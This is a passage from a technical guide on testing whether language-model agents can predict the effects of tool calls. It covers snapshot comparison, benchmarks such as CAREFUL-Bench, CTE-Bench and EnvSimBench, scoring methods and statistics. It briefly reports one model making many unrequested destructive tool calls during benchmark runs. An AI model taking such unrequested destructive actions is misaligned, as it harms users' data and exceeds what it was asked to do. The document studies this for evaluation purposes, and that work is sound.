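*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to software. Of these, 2,170 had no description. A language-model checker judged that 1,907 (11.2%) of the other 17,030 had descriptions that did not match their code. About a quarter of those mismatches were side effects that the description left out. One tool was described as converting PDF files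 locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another, according to its description, asked for the user's approval before sending an order to an exchange, but it sent the order without asking.

MCP also lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 registered tools and found these labels common but too coarse to describe what a call does. The labels may also be false, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project says client software should not trust them unless they come from a trusted server.

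Reading the code helps when it is available, but *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) points out that no general method can decide whether a piece of code has side effects. Running a tool once can prove that it has a particular effect, but no number of runs can prove that it has no others.

### Comparing the state before and after a call

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a fresh copy of the environment in a known state.
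2. Save a snapshot of the whole environment state, including data that no reply displays.
3. Run one call, and save the reply and the command that actually ran, since the harness may have altered it.
4. Save a second snapshot and compare it with the first.
5. Go back to a fresh copy and repeat with other arguments and other states, including some where the call should fail.

Each recording needs a fresh copy of the tool because earlier calls can change later results. For example, a tool that issues ticket numbers gives a different reply every time.

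Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use the same comparison to score whole tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They match records by identifier and sort the differences into three groups. With $B$ and $A$ for the records before and after, and $k(x)$ for the identifier of record $x$:

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \{x \in A : k(x) \notin k(B)\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{del}} = \{x \in B : k(x) \notin k(A)\}$$

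$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(x, x') : x \in B,\ x' \in A,\ k(x) = k(x'),\ x \neq x'\}$$

They also require every difference to be either one the task calls for or a change to one of a few ignored fields, such as "last updated" times. Anything else counts as a side effect. The same rule is useful for an answer key because it makes the evaluator look at changes nobody expected.

Take the `move_file` tool from the earlier example, which overwrites files without warning. Four recordings of the same call, moving `report.pdf` from the inbox to the archive, might look like this:

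| Starting state | Reply | Change in state |
|---|---|---|
| Report in inbox, archive empty | "ok" | Report moves to the archive |
| Report in inbox, last month's `report.pdf` in archive | "ok" | Report moves, last month's file disappears |
| No report in inbox | "file not found" | None |
| The state after the first recording | "file not found" | None |

Only the second recording shows the overwriting. An evaluator who took starting states from the benchmark, where the archive is always empty, would leave the most important effect out of the key.

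The evaluator can also work out the tool's general properties from the recordings. A tool is a write if any successful call changes the state. If no recorded call does, the evaluator can treat it as a read, though an unrecorded call might still change the state. The tool's write footprint is the set of records it changes, here the two file paths. To find what a tool reads, the evaluator can alter one part of the starting state at a time and check whether the result changes.

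The evaluator tests idempotence by repeating a call from the state the first call left and checking, for every starting state, that nothing more changes. The fourth recording passes this test, but the two calls return different replies, so an agent that knows the call is safe to repeat may not know what the repeat will return.

Testing whether a call is idempotent doesn't show whether its order matters. Trofimov and Novikov note that increments to a counter can run in any order but are not idempotent, whereas a deletion is idempotent but its order relative to other calls matters. Whether order matters depends on the pair of calls, so the evaluator has to run pairs in both orders.

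### Preconditions, and tools that contradict their documentation

A precondition is something that must be true for a tool call to work. The idea comes from automated planning, where the STRIPS and PDDL formalisms describe each action by its preconditions and effects. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to infer both from a tool's documentation and from before-and-after records. Babu and Iyer observe that failed calls can suggest missing preconditions, although their experiments relied mainly on successful calls.

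A single failed call rarely shows which condition caused the failure, because several things may be wrong at once. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, therefore test each documented precondition with two calls, one that meets it and one that breaks it, each in a fresh environment. They confirmed seven defects across 34 state-changing tools in four agent benchmarks. In the telecom part of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the documentation of `refuel_data` requires an active phone line, but the check was disabled in the code. A call for a suspended line added 40 GB and billed the customer $80. In MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system, the software returns "executed successfully" for each write but changes no records.

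When a tool's recorded behaviour differs from its documentation, the answer key should include both. An agent that predicts an error for the suspended line has read the documentation correctly, and it could only have learned the actual behaviour by using this tool. The evaluator should therefore report these items separately. A gain on them after training is good evidence that the agent learned from what the tool did, but a wrong answer is no evidence of misunderstanding.

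Coverage is the weak point of the method. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects to test their own checker. In 29 of the 33 misses they analysed, the checker had a rule for the defect, but no call exposed it. On tau2-bench, 96 of 180 rule checks gave no verdict because no call reached the relevant state.

### A worked case: CAREFUL-Bench

In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) recorded the effects of all 128 functions in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The functions belong to eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging app, a trading account and a car. None of the function descriptions given to the model state that a call deletes, sends or pays.

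The recordings came from 5,188 traces and a set of probes. The traces were BFCL's 800 reference solutions and 4,388 logged conversations from six models, which supplied realistic mistakes. For the probes, Kovalenko and Redchych called each function from up to 40 states per service until they had 20 successes. They took arguments from the reference solutions where they could and otherwise made them up from the documented types. This gave 2,041 successful calls.

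Because a simulator may report failure without raising an error, a call counted as failed if it raised an error, returned an error field or returned a false status flag.

The result was 79 reads and 49 writes, 16 of them not idempotent. An evaluator who labels tools by intuition is likely to get several of these labels wrong. Deleting a file with `rm` is idempotent, because the second attempt fails harmlessly, and so is cancelling an order, but copying a file with `cp` is not. Changing directory with `cd` is idempotent for a named subfolder but not for `cd ..`, which moves up another level each time.

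Some labels rest on little evidence or depend on which state is compared. One weather function always returns an error by design, and it is labeled a read because 82 failed calls changed nothing. The `cd` function changes only the current directory, which BFCL stores as hidden state, and the published counts add up to 128 only if `cd` is among the 79 reads. A test of whether agents know their tools' effects should label `cd` a write, because every later command with a relative path depends on the current directory.

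Kovalenko and Redchych also left four items out of their snapshots, including random-number generators, a clock reading and a stored price quote that `get_flight_cost` creates and `book_flight` uses. With the quote excluded, `get_flight_cost` appears to have no effect, although `book_flight` depends on it. Excluding a field removes noise but may also hide an effect, so the evaluator should check whether any other tool uses that field.

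### Why "destructive" needs human judgment

Comparing snapshots can show that a record disappeared, but not whether the loss matters to anyone. Kovalenko and Redchych judged writes by their consequences, as in their earlier work. They used three signals from the recordings to propose candidates: a deleted entry, a changed balance, and a new entry in someone else's inbox or timeline. The two authors and two language models then labelled every function without seeing one another's answers.

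Two people and two models judged whether each of the 49 writes was destructive. All four agreed on 38, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. The people and the models took opposite sides on three writes: overwriting a file's contents, removing an empty directory and filing a support ticket. The models came from one company and agreed on 48 of the 49, so majority voting would have given their shared opinion too much weight. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore marked a function as destructive if any annotator did. This gave 24 functions, compared with 17 in an earlier majority vote of three annotators.

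The number of calls counted as destructive depends heavily on where the boundary is drawn. In the same runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by one annotator's labels and 201 by the final labels. Definitions also differ between projects. Under MCP's labels, a tool that only adds things is not destructive, so sending an email would not count, but it does in CAREFUL-Bench. A test question that asks whether a call is destructive therefore partly tests whether the model shares the evaluator's definition. Asking what the call will change avoids this problem, because the answer can be checked against the snapshots.

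### Choosing effects that the task score misses

The evaluator then has to choose which effects in the key to test. The most informative are those the task checker does not cover, because an agent can be wrong about them without losing points.

To find the gaps, the evaluator has to read the checker's code. After each user turn, BFCL runs the reference solution on a second copy of the services and compares the two. The turn passes if the public data match and every result from the reference calls appears somewhere among the model's results. Kovalenko and Redchych identify what this leaves out:

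- Hidden state does not count. The comparison skips the file system's current directory, so a wrong `cd` matters only if a later call exposes it.
- Extra calls are free if the public data end up the same. A model can delete a file and recreate it, or read the same inbox four times, without losing anything.
- The reference solutions use only 81 of the 128 functions. The other 47 have documentation and the model can call them, but no task needs them.

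The unused functions are a good test of whether the agent's knowledge extends beyond the solutions that training rewarded. The agent may still have called them during training, so the evaluator should search the training logs first.

A checker can also miss an effect it appears to test. The reference solutions in tau2-bench never refuel a suspended line, so the disabled check never affects them. Bellibatlu and colleagues modified 1,120 of these solutions to suspend the line before the refuel and resume it afterwards. The benchmark gave full marks to all 1,120 runs with the faulty tool and failed all 1,120 after the researchers repaired it.

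*ProbeID* (2026) tests whether a tool still behaves like a trusted recording. In its tests, altered tools gave wrong values in 93 of the 1,476 agent calls that the researchers could check. The wrong values reached 15 of 16 tasks, and the benchmark still reported success on every one.

An effect that the checker misses makes a fair question only if the agent could have learned about it from the documentation, a reply or a later call. A wrong directory qualifies, because the next file listing reveals it. But suppose a service writes to an internal log that no tool can read and no document mentions. The evaluator can see the write in the snapshots, but an agent could only guess at it, so questions about it don't measure the agent's understanding. It is therefore worth recording, for each effect in the key, whether the checker tests it and where an agent could have observed it.

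### Separating test items from training data

An agent that saw a call in training may simply remember the reply. The evaluator can hold back items in three ways, and each supports a different conclusion:

| What is new in the test | What stays familiar | What correct answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Tool and kind of state | The agent has not just memorised whole calls |
| Starting state | Tool and arguments | Its prediction depends on the state |
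| Tool | Nothing specific | It can work out effects from a description or general knowledge |

The choice can greatly change the result. In their earlier work on small agents, Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on 18 office tools. Its task score rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 52% to 81% on new kinds of task with distractors in the tool list. On an online shop whose tools it had never seen, the score rose only from 74% to 83%. The shop had less room for improvement, and task scores don't measure effect knowledge, but an evaluator who tested only familiar tasks would have greatly overstated how far the training carried over.

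The recordings should be split by conversation rather than by assigning individual calls at random, because consecutive calls in one conversation share most of their state. Closely related tools should also stay on the same side of the split. For example, one office tool fetches a single contact and another fetches several, so an agent trained on the first has effectively seen the second.

For new starting states, the best items pair the same call with two states that lead to different results, such as calling `move_file` when the archive is empty and when it already contains last month's report. An agent that gives the same answer for both states gets at most one right.

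### Random, time-dependent and irreversible tools

A recording can serve as the correct answer only if the tool would behave the same way again. An evaluator can arrange this in a simulator. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance work, supplies its own clock, fixes the random seed and derives identifiers from the data. An automatic check rebuilds the starting state from the same inputs and confirms that the two snapshots are identical byte for byte. Where identifiers remain random, *AgentSkiller* (2026) compares the changes that two runs make rather than their final states, so a different order number does not count as a different effect.

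Command-line tools are harder to reset because part of the state is in running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that some agent frameworks undo only file edits. A server started by an earlier call then keeps running with settings that no longer match its files, so the next recording is wrong.

If a tool is inherently random, the evaluator should run the call many times from the same snapshot and record how often each result occurs. This can still miss rare effects. If the payment tool charges twice in one call out of 1,000, twenty recordings would miss the double charge 98% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 recordings to have a 95% chance of catching it. For effects this rare, reading the code is more efficient.

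Live services also change. *ProbeID* replayed identical calls to 59 live tools over eleven weeks. Sixteen tools gave noisy replies, and seven drifted beyond their own noise. Three of the seven changed because reinstalling the same version brought in a different release of a library they depend on. The evaluator should therefore date each recording, make it twice to measure the noise, and repeat a sample of the recordings just before the test.

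Evaluators usually replace payments, emails and other irreversible calls with a stand-in. *CFAgentBench* checks the arguments of such a call, logs it as not executed and replies that the call is waiting for human approval. This is safe, but the recording then describes the stand-in instead of a real payment. Testing whether the agent knows what a payment does requires a simulated bank whose balances change.

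Simulated services also omit some effects of actions. In BFCL's trading account, placing an order does not reduce the balance. An agent that predicts a lower balance has a reasonable idea of how brokers work but gets a test item about the balance wrong, while one that has learned the simulator's quirk gets it right. Unless the test is meant to detect familiarity with that simulator, the evaluator should drop the item.

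## Testing whether an agent can predict the result of a tool call

In an effect prediction test, the evaluator shows the agent a situation and a tool call, asks what the call will return or change, and compares the answer with a recording of what happened when the call ran. The agent never makes the call itself. Because the evaluator picks the calls, the agent can't avoid a tool it doesn't understand, as it might during a task.

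### Writing the questions

The information in the prompt determines what a question tests. If the prompt contains the tool's code and the whole state, an agent can work out the result without having used the tool before. If it contains only the conversation so far and the tool's description, the agent has to infer the state from the conversation and rely on what it knows about the tool. The second prompt is closer to what the agent sees during a task, so it is better for finding out what the agent learned in training. Using both prompts also helps to locate a failure, because an agent that answers correctly only when it can see the state may understand the tool but have lost track of the state.

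Questions should cover what a tool call changes as well as what it returns. An agent can predict that `move_file` will return "ok" without knowing that the tool overwrites existing files. Asking which files the destination folder will contain after the call, and what will be in them, tests whether the agent knows this.

Some details of a tool's reply are unpredictable, such as the number of a new ticket. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) avoids them by prompting the model to predict only the names and types of the fields in structured replies. These predictions are easy to score, but a model can describe the fields of a bank's reply correctly without knowing whether a transfer raises or lowers the balance. It is better to ask for the values and score only the predictable ones.

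### Three ways to score an answer

**Likelihood.** The evaluator can skip the question and measure how probable the model finds the real reply. With $h$ for the history, $a$ for the call and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the tokens of the reply, the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid h, a, y_{<i})$$

A lower value means a better prediction. The measure requires the model's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many hosted models, but it doesn't depend on whether the model will or can answer questions.

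Zhang and colleagues scored each position in the reply separately because routine text, such as the header that opens every terminal reply, lowers the loss. Unpredictable text raises it. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) gives identifiers, product names and random strings as examples. A random identifier of eight hexadecimal digits adds about 22 to the loss ($8\ln 16 \approx 22$), whereas giving a probability of only 1% to the word that reports success or failure adds 4.6. The paper's training method therefore replaces $-\log p$ with $1-p$, which caps the loss for any token at 1. An evaluator can score predictions with the same quantity.

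A low loss can also mean that the model is used to the notation. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) measures the perplexity of state descriptions (the exponential of the average loss) and treats it as a sign of how familiar the text is to the model, not as a measure of the environment itself.

Comparing two possible replies removes much of this. Suppose a refund call returns $o$ on an unrefunded order and $o'$ on an order that already has its refund. In each state, the evaluator computes

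$$d = \log p(o \mid h, a) - \log p(o' \mid h, a)$$

The model is right if $d$ is positive for the unrefunded order and negative for the other. Wording common to both replies largely cancels out, and testing both states shows whether the model prefers one reply regardless of the state.

In **exact-match** scoring, the model writes out its prediction, and a program checks whether it is identical to the real result. This requires no judgment about meaning, but it fails correct predictions that are worded differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, call exact match a conservative lower bound for this reason, especially in TextWorld, a text adventure in which several descriptions can fit the same state.

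Another model, or a formula for semantic similarity, can score a prediction by its meaning. This allows for different wordings, but it may also accept wrong facts. Li, Wang and colleagues asked models to predict the replies of a large collection of web services. Without examples, GPT-4o matched none of the replies exactly but scored 58.7 out of 100 on BERTScore, a similarity measure. In one case, a model they had trained answered a request for Japanese bank codes with a tidy list of invented banks. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports a similar weakness in its language-model judge, which was unreliable and gave high scores to some meaningless predictions.

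Suppose an account holds $470 and the call transfers $50 out of it. The real reply is `{"status": "ok", "balance": 420, "ref": "9f3c"}`.

| Predicted reply | Exact match | Exact match without `ref` | Judge of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"status": "ok", "balance": 420, "ref": "1b7d"}` | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Transfer complete, new balance 420" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| `{"status": "ok", "balance": 470, "ref": "1b7d"}` | Wrong | Wrong | May pass |

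The last prediction is the only one that misses the effect of the transfer. Exact match, ignoring the random field, is the best main score for structured replies, provided that the evaluator counts badly formatted answers separately. A judge is useful for free text once the evaluator has tested it. One way to test it is to change a decisive value in some real replies and reword others, then count how many altered replies the judge accepts and how many reworded ones it rejects.

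### Effect steps in CTE-Bench

Even an exact score is misleading if most of the questions have obvious answers. Xinran Zhang's *CTE-Bench*, released in September 2026, addresses this by altering a running service and separately scoring the responses that change as a result.

The benchmark has 255 scenarios built on six small Python services: a login service whose tokens expire, a bank ledger, a shopping cart, an in-memory file system, a rate limiter and a booking system. Each scenario consists of the service's code, 5 to 56 past calls with their responses, one change, and 40 future calls fixed in advance. Each model predicts the 40 responses one at a time, for a total of 10,200 predictions.

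In 210 scenarios the alteration changes one token of the code, either inverting a condition (150) or moving a numeric threshold (60). In the other 45 it overwrites stored data instead, either moving the service's clock (30) or changing a rate-limit counter (15). The alteration takes effect after the past calls, and the state they built up remains. To find the correct answers, a program replays the past calls on a fresh copy of the service, applies the alteration and runs the 40 future calls. It then runs the same calls without the alteration. An effect step is a future call whose response differs between the two runs, and the benchmark has 2,476 of them.

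The paper's worked scenario uses the rate limiter, which counts the requests made under each key and refuses those above a limit. One edit replaces a 0 with a 1 in the code, and from then on the function `hit_fixed` refuses any request of size 1. This changes six of the 40 responses:

| Future call | Response before the edit | Response after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 8: request of size 1, key k2 | Accepted, count 1 | Refused |
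| 9: request of size 3, key k2 | Accepted, count 4 | Accepted, count 3 |
| 30: request of size 1 | Accepted | Refused |
| 31: reset the counters | 2 cleared | 1 cleared |
| 35: request of size 1, key k1 | Accepted, count 1 | Refused |
| 36: read the count for key k1 | 1 | 0 |

The results of calls 8, 30 and 35 change because the edited code rejects those calls. Calls 9, 31 and 36 run the same code as before, but the counters have different values because the rejected requests never added to them.

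A model that replays the old service gets 34 of 40 steps right (85%) and none of the effect steps. A model that accounts for the edit but not its consequences for the counters gets 37 of 40 right (92.5%) and half of the effect steps. The two models differ by 7.5 points in overall accuracy and by 50 points in accuracy on effect steps.

Replaying the old service scores 75.7% on the whole benchmark, higher than any of the four tested models, although all four correctly predicted many effect steps that replaying gets wrong. Checking only whether a model predicts success or failure is no better a test, because always guessing the most common outcome scores 76.8%.

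The same idea works for an agent's ordinary tools, without editing any code. The evaluator chooses a simple rule, such as "the tool returns what it returned last time" or "the call succeeds", and separately scores the recorded calls where the rule fails. On those calls, an agent relying on habit would make a different prediction from one that knows what the tool does. For `move_file`, the rule "the call leaves every other file intact" fails only when the archive already contains a report with the same name.

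### What the model sees of its earlier calls

Predicting call 36 in the example is much easier for a model that knows what happened in call 35. CTE-Bench therefore has three protocols, which differ in what the prompt contains besides the code, the alteration and the call in question:

- With answers revealed, the prompt contains the 20 most recent calls, each with its correct response. An earlier wrong prediction does no harm.
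- With no feedback, it contains all the past calls from before the alteration and leaves out the earlier future calls.
- In free rollout, it contains the 20 most recent calls, but future calls appear with the model's own predictions, so one error can lead to others.

The scores below are the percentages of effect steps that each model predicted exactly. The last row gives the score for a rule that repeats the latest visible response to the same call.

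| Model | Answers revealed | No feedback | Free rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 61.2 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7 | 29.0 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54.3 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4 | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| Repeat the last response | 19.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The models got 54.3% to 61.7% of effect steps right when they could see the correct earlier answers, and 23.2% to 33.2% when they could not. Changing the protocol moved scores by 28 to 37 points, while the best and worst models were only 7.4 points apart under the easiest protocol. Scores from different protocols therefore cannot be compared, even for the same model.

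In the no-feedback protocol, part of the drop comes from missing information. The prompt omits any future calls that come before the one being predicted, along with their responses, so a model predicting call 36 doesn't know that call 35 took place. Free rollout is a fairer test of how well a model can simulate the service unaided, because the model sees the recent calls and lacks only the correct responses. Even in free rollout, the first error came at the second or third call in the median scenario. Only DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted any scenario without an error, and it did so in three of the 255.

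The right protocol depends on how the agent will work. Revealing the answers closely matches the situation of an agent that reads each reply before making the next call. Free rollout suits an agent that writes a script of 20 calls and runs it in one go, because that agent has to anticipate every response.

These scores do not set an upper limit for current models, because none of the four models tested was among the strongest available in late 2026, and three ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Formatting errors also lowered Sonnet's scores, because the scoring program could not parse 13.5% to 16.7% of its answers.

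### Catching changes that never happened

A model could do well on effect steps by expecting every edit to change the service's responses. To catch this, each CTE-Bench scenario has a no-effect version with the same service, past calls and future calls, but a different edit that changes none of the responses. In that version, predicting the old service's responses is always correct.

With answers revealed, DeepSeek V4-Flash got 78.8% of the companion calls right and Kimi K2.5 got 75.0%. The companions also test whether a model recognises harmless edits on sight or works through their consequences. In 114 of them, the edit changes at least one response in another scenario with the same service, so the model has to check whether it affects these calls. Both models did worse on these companions than on those whose edits never change any response in the benchmark, by 6.5 and 3.9 points.

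Xinran Zhang counts every well-formed wrong answer on a companion as an invented change, though some are probably ordinary mistakes. On the main scenarios, the same two models got 79.6% and 75.3% of the unaffected calls right, almost exactly their scores on the companions, so they may get about a fifth to a quarter of such calls wrong regardless of the edit. Asking the models for the same 40 predictions without any edit would show how many of the errors come from the edit.

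The companion score is also misleading on its own, since a model can raise it by ignoring edits. When DeepSeek V4-Flash got an effect step wrong, it gave the old service's response 34.3% of the time, a habit that doesn't lower the companion score. The benchmark's instructions therefore call for reporting both scores side by side, without averaging them. A model that replays the old service scores 0% on effect steps and 100% on the companions, and an average of 50% would hide its failure on effect steps.

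### One call at a time in EnvSimBench

CTE-Bench tests only the responses, so it cannot show whether a model predicts state changes that no response reports. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of both the response and the state changes. The model is given the complete state before one call, the call and the tool's code, and it writes the response and a list of changes to the state. A program applies the predicted changes to the old state and checks whether the result equals the real new state. Every question starts from a correct state, so an error on one doesn't affect the next.

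The 400 questions come from 167 simulated environments, such as a fund manager's records and a login system. Liu and colleagues sorted them by how many changes the tool call makes, then tested seven models with reasoning switched off. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

| Type of call | Questions | Reply predicted exactly | New state predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 20 | 15–95% | 100% |
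| Succeeds, changes nothing | 80 | 65–84% | 99–100% |
| Makes 1 or 2 changes | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| Makes 3 to 6 changes | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| Makes 7 to 12 changes | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

The near-perfect scores in the first two rows mean little, because a model that always predicts "no change" gets the state right in all 100 of those questions. That model would score 25% on the whole benchmark, where the tested models scored between 32.5% and 42.3%. The calls that change something correspond to effect steps here, and the models scored between 10% and 23% on them.

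Models often predicted a call's reply correctly without knowing what the call had changed. On calls with five changes, GLM-5 correctly predicted the reply in 90% of cases and the new state in 2%. A model could also know a call's effect and get the reply wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted only 15% of the replies to failing calls, largely because it wrote "Security not found" where the tool returned the same message inside a structured record. In those cases it had understood that the call would fail and change nothing.

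Some wrongly predicted states reveal a real misunderstanding. In one question, the prompt showed a task as "in progress" and the call marked it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error because the task was "already completed", Gemini 3.1 Pro because of an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 because the task didn't exist. Task managers often have checks like these, but this one didn't raise any of the three errors. The models apparently relied on how such software usually works, although the prompt included the code and the state.

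Other predicted states are wrong because the tool sets a value only when it runs, such as a timestamp, and the model can't know it in advance. Among wrong predictions for calls with three or more changes, 23% to 28% involved such a value. All seven models failed a question about a one-time password where the five changes included such a value. The evaluator can avoid this by putting the clock reading in the prompt or leaving the field out of the comparison. Liu and colleagues did neither, so their scores understate what the models knew, though most of the failures had other causes.

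The number of changes a call makes is also only a rough guide to how hard its result is to predict. A call that blocks ten consecutive days in a calendar makes ten changes, but they all follow one pattern, and six models predicted them all. In a larger set of 1,300 questions, with 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12, accuracy in predicting the new state fell from 53–81% at one change to 1–6% at five, then rose to 6–24% at seven. For an agent's own tools, grouping the questions by kind of effect, such as the main change, side effects on other records, and refusals, is more informative.

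### Getting the model to answer as well as it can

A model may score low because it cannot express what it knows. This is a particular risk after agent training, which rarely includes prediction tasks. When asked to predict a call's result, the trained agent may make the call or write a plan instead. The evaluator would then mistake this change of habit for a loss of knowledge.

Worked examples in the prompt can greatly change the result. Li, Wang and colleagues asked seven models to predict the next state of ALFWorld. Three examples raised GPT-5's score from 35.1%, the lowest of the seven, to 67.1%, the second highest. Its TextWorld score rose from 9.2% to 44.3%. GPT-4o's TextWorld score rose from 7.9% to 42.2% with ten examples and stayed there with 50. But on WebShop, three examples lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 58.8% to 56.7%. The evaluator should therefore try prompts with and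 without examples.

Examples in the prompt can reveal the environment's rules as well as the answer format. The evaluator can teach only the format by taking examples from a different tool. If predictions improve only with examples from the tested tool, that suggests the model learned the tool's effect from the prompt.

Training a model to predict results can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 5,000 transitions from environments outside their test. Its share of exact replies rose from 27.0% to 72.8%, but its share of correct states rose only from 29.5% to 35.0%. Most of the improvement was in the form of its answers and in recognising calls that change nothing. On calls that make three to six changes, its share of correct states fell from 22.5% to 10.5%.

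Reasoning before the answer helps on some tests. On 233 CTE-Bench scenarios with answers revealed, DeepSeek V4-Flash got 62.3% of the effect steps right without reasoning and 81.1% with it. In EnvSimBench, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on calls that change the state from 10.0% to 19.0%, but it changed the other six models' scores by less than 3 points. The evaluator should use the same reasoning setting for every model in a comparison, and preferably test both settings.

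Letting the model look things up can matter even more. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could make up to six read-only queries and run small programs before predicting the result of a call. Compared with a single prediction from a prepared summary of the environment, this raised accuracy from 6.9% to 41.1% on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and from 5.9% to 82.2% on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the low scores mostly reflected missing information about the environment's state. But a model with read-only access can run a search whose result it is asked to predict, so a test of knowledge should allow lookups only on questions about calls that change something.

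A reasonable minimum is to ask the agent directly for the result, ask again with worked examples, and ask it to choose between two possible replies. If token probabilities are available, the evaluator can also compare two replies as described above, which needs no written answer. It also helps to include some questions that contain their own answer, such as showing the agent a real reply and asking it to restate the reply in the required format, because an agent that fails these has a formatting problem.

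Every form of the test should also go to the base model, whose score shows how much an agent can predict from general knowledge of files, shops and databases alone. If the trained agent does worse than the base model on direct questions but equally well when choosing between replies, the most likely explanation is that it has become worse at answering questions.

### Comparing an agent before and after training

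The following procedure uses these tests to compare two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one from before the agent training and one from after.

1. Choose the recorded calls before looking at any results, using tools or states that the training tasks did not contain. Include calls where a simple rule fails and matched calls where it holds.
2. Set aside a small group of scenarios for choosing prompts. For each checkpoint, pick the best form of question on this group and use it on the rest. Choosing the form on the test scenarios would inflate the scores.
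3. Ask both checkpoints the same questions, with the same reasoning setting and limit on length, and run each at least twice.
4. Score exact matches separately for effect steps and for calls without an effect, and report how many answers the scoring program could not parse.
5. Calculate the difference between the checkpoints with an interval that resamples whole scenarios.

Repeated runs are necessary because a model's answers vary between runs. When Xinran Zhang ran Kimi K2.5 twice on the same questions on the same day, the two scores on effect steps were close, at 64.5% and 63.3%, but the answers were identical on only 65.4% of the steps. A list of effects that an agent appears to have learned between two checkpoints will therefore include many for which the answer changed by chance.

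Resampling whole scenarios matters because predictions within a scenario depend on each other. One misread edit can spoil ten answers. The evaluator draws as many scenarios as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. For each drawn scenario, the evaluator takes all the effect steps for both checkpoints. With $c_s$ for the number that a checkpoint got right in scenario $s$ and $n_s$ for the number of effect steps, the difference is

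$$\hat d = \frac{\sum_s \left(c_s^{\text{after}} - c_s^{\text{before}}\right)}{\sum_s n_s}$$

Repeating the draw about 2,000 times gives 2,000 differences, and the middle 95% of them form the interval.

On CTE-Bench, DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 61.2% on the 2,476 effect steps with answers revealed. The margin of error would be about ±1.9 points if the steps were independent, but resampling scenarios gives ±3.1. The variance is about 2.6 times as large, so the 2,476 steps carry as much information as roughly 950 independent ones. In free rollout, where errors spread from call to call, the variance is about 5 times what it would be if the steps were independent.

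This factor $D$ goes into the number of effect steps needed. If exactly one of the two checkpoints is right on a share $q$ of the steps, then detecting a true difference $d$ in four out of five experiments takes about

$$n \approx D \cdot \frac{7.84\,(q - d^2)}{d^2}$$

Suppose $q = 0.25$ and $D = 2.6$. Detecting a difference of 10 points then takes about 490 effect steps, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 2,000. With ten effect steps per scenario, as in CTE-Bench, this is about 50 and 200 scenarios. In free rollout, the numbers double.

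Using the same questions for both checkpoints reduces the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty between scenarios cancel out. Xinran Zhang compared Kimi's scores on the original services and on renamed copies, using 202 scenarios and two runs of each version. The difference was −2.7 points, with an interval from −4.6 to −0.8, which is narrower than the interval around either version's score.

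An interval can also be too narrow. The 210 CTE-Bench scenarios with edited code share only 49 distinct edits, and a model that misunderstands an edit may fail every scenario that uses it, so resampling the edits would be safer. Resampling can understate uncertainty in small groups too. In EnvSimBench's larger set, DeepSeek-V3.2 got none of the 100 questions with twelve changes right, so every resample gave zero and the interval ran from 0% to 0%, although the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

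The pattern across the scores matters more than any one of them:

| Change after agent training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Effect steps improve, calls without an effect hold steady | The agent predicts these effects better |
| Effect steps improve, calls without an effect get worse | The agent expects changes more often, whether or not they happen |
| Average likelihood improves, effect steps don't | The agent has learned how the tools format their replies |
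| Direct questions get worse, choices between replies hold steady | The agent has become worse at answering questions |
| All scores hold steady while the task score rises | The gain probably came from something other than better prediction of these effects |

None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs, because resampling scenarios changes the questions but not the two checkpoints. To attribute a change in prediction to the training method rather than to one trained model, evaluators need to repeat the training with at least three different random seeds and check whether the change appears in each run.

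## Testing whether an agent can explain effects and act on them

In a prediction quiz, such as an exact-match test, the agent predicts the result of a given tool call. This doesn't show whether the agent can state the general rule a tool follows, or whether it considers a call's effects during a task without being asked.

### Exploring an undocumented function

An explanation test needs a tool whose behaviour the agent cannot look up. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, Ashok, Thomason and May (2026) built a test named PAU from 741 small Python functions in public coding benchmarks. They deleted the documentation and renamed every function `test_func` and its arguments `arg0`, `arg1` and so on. The model sees two example calls with their results and can then call the function up to 25 times, but it never sees the code.

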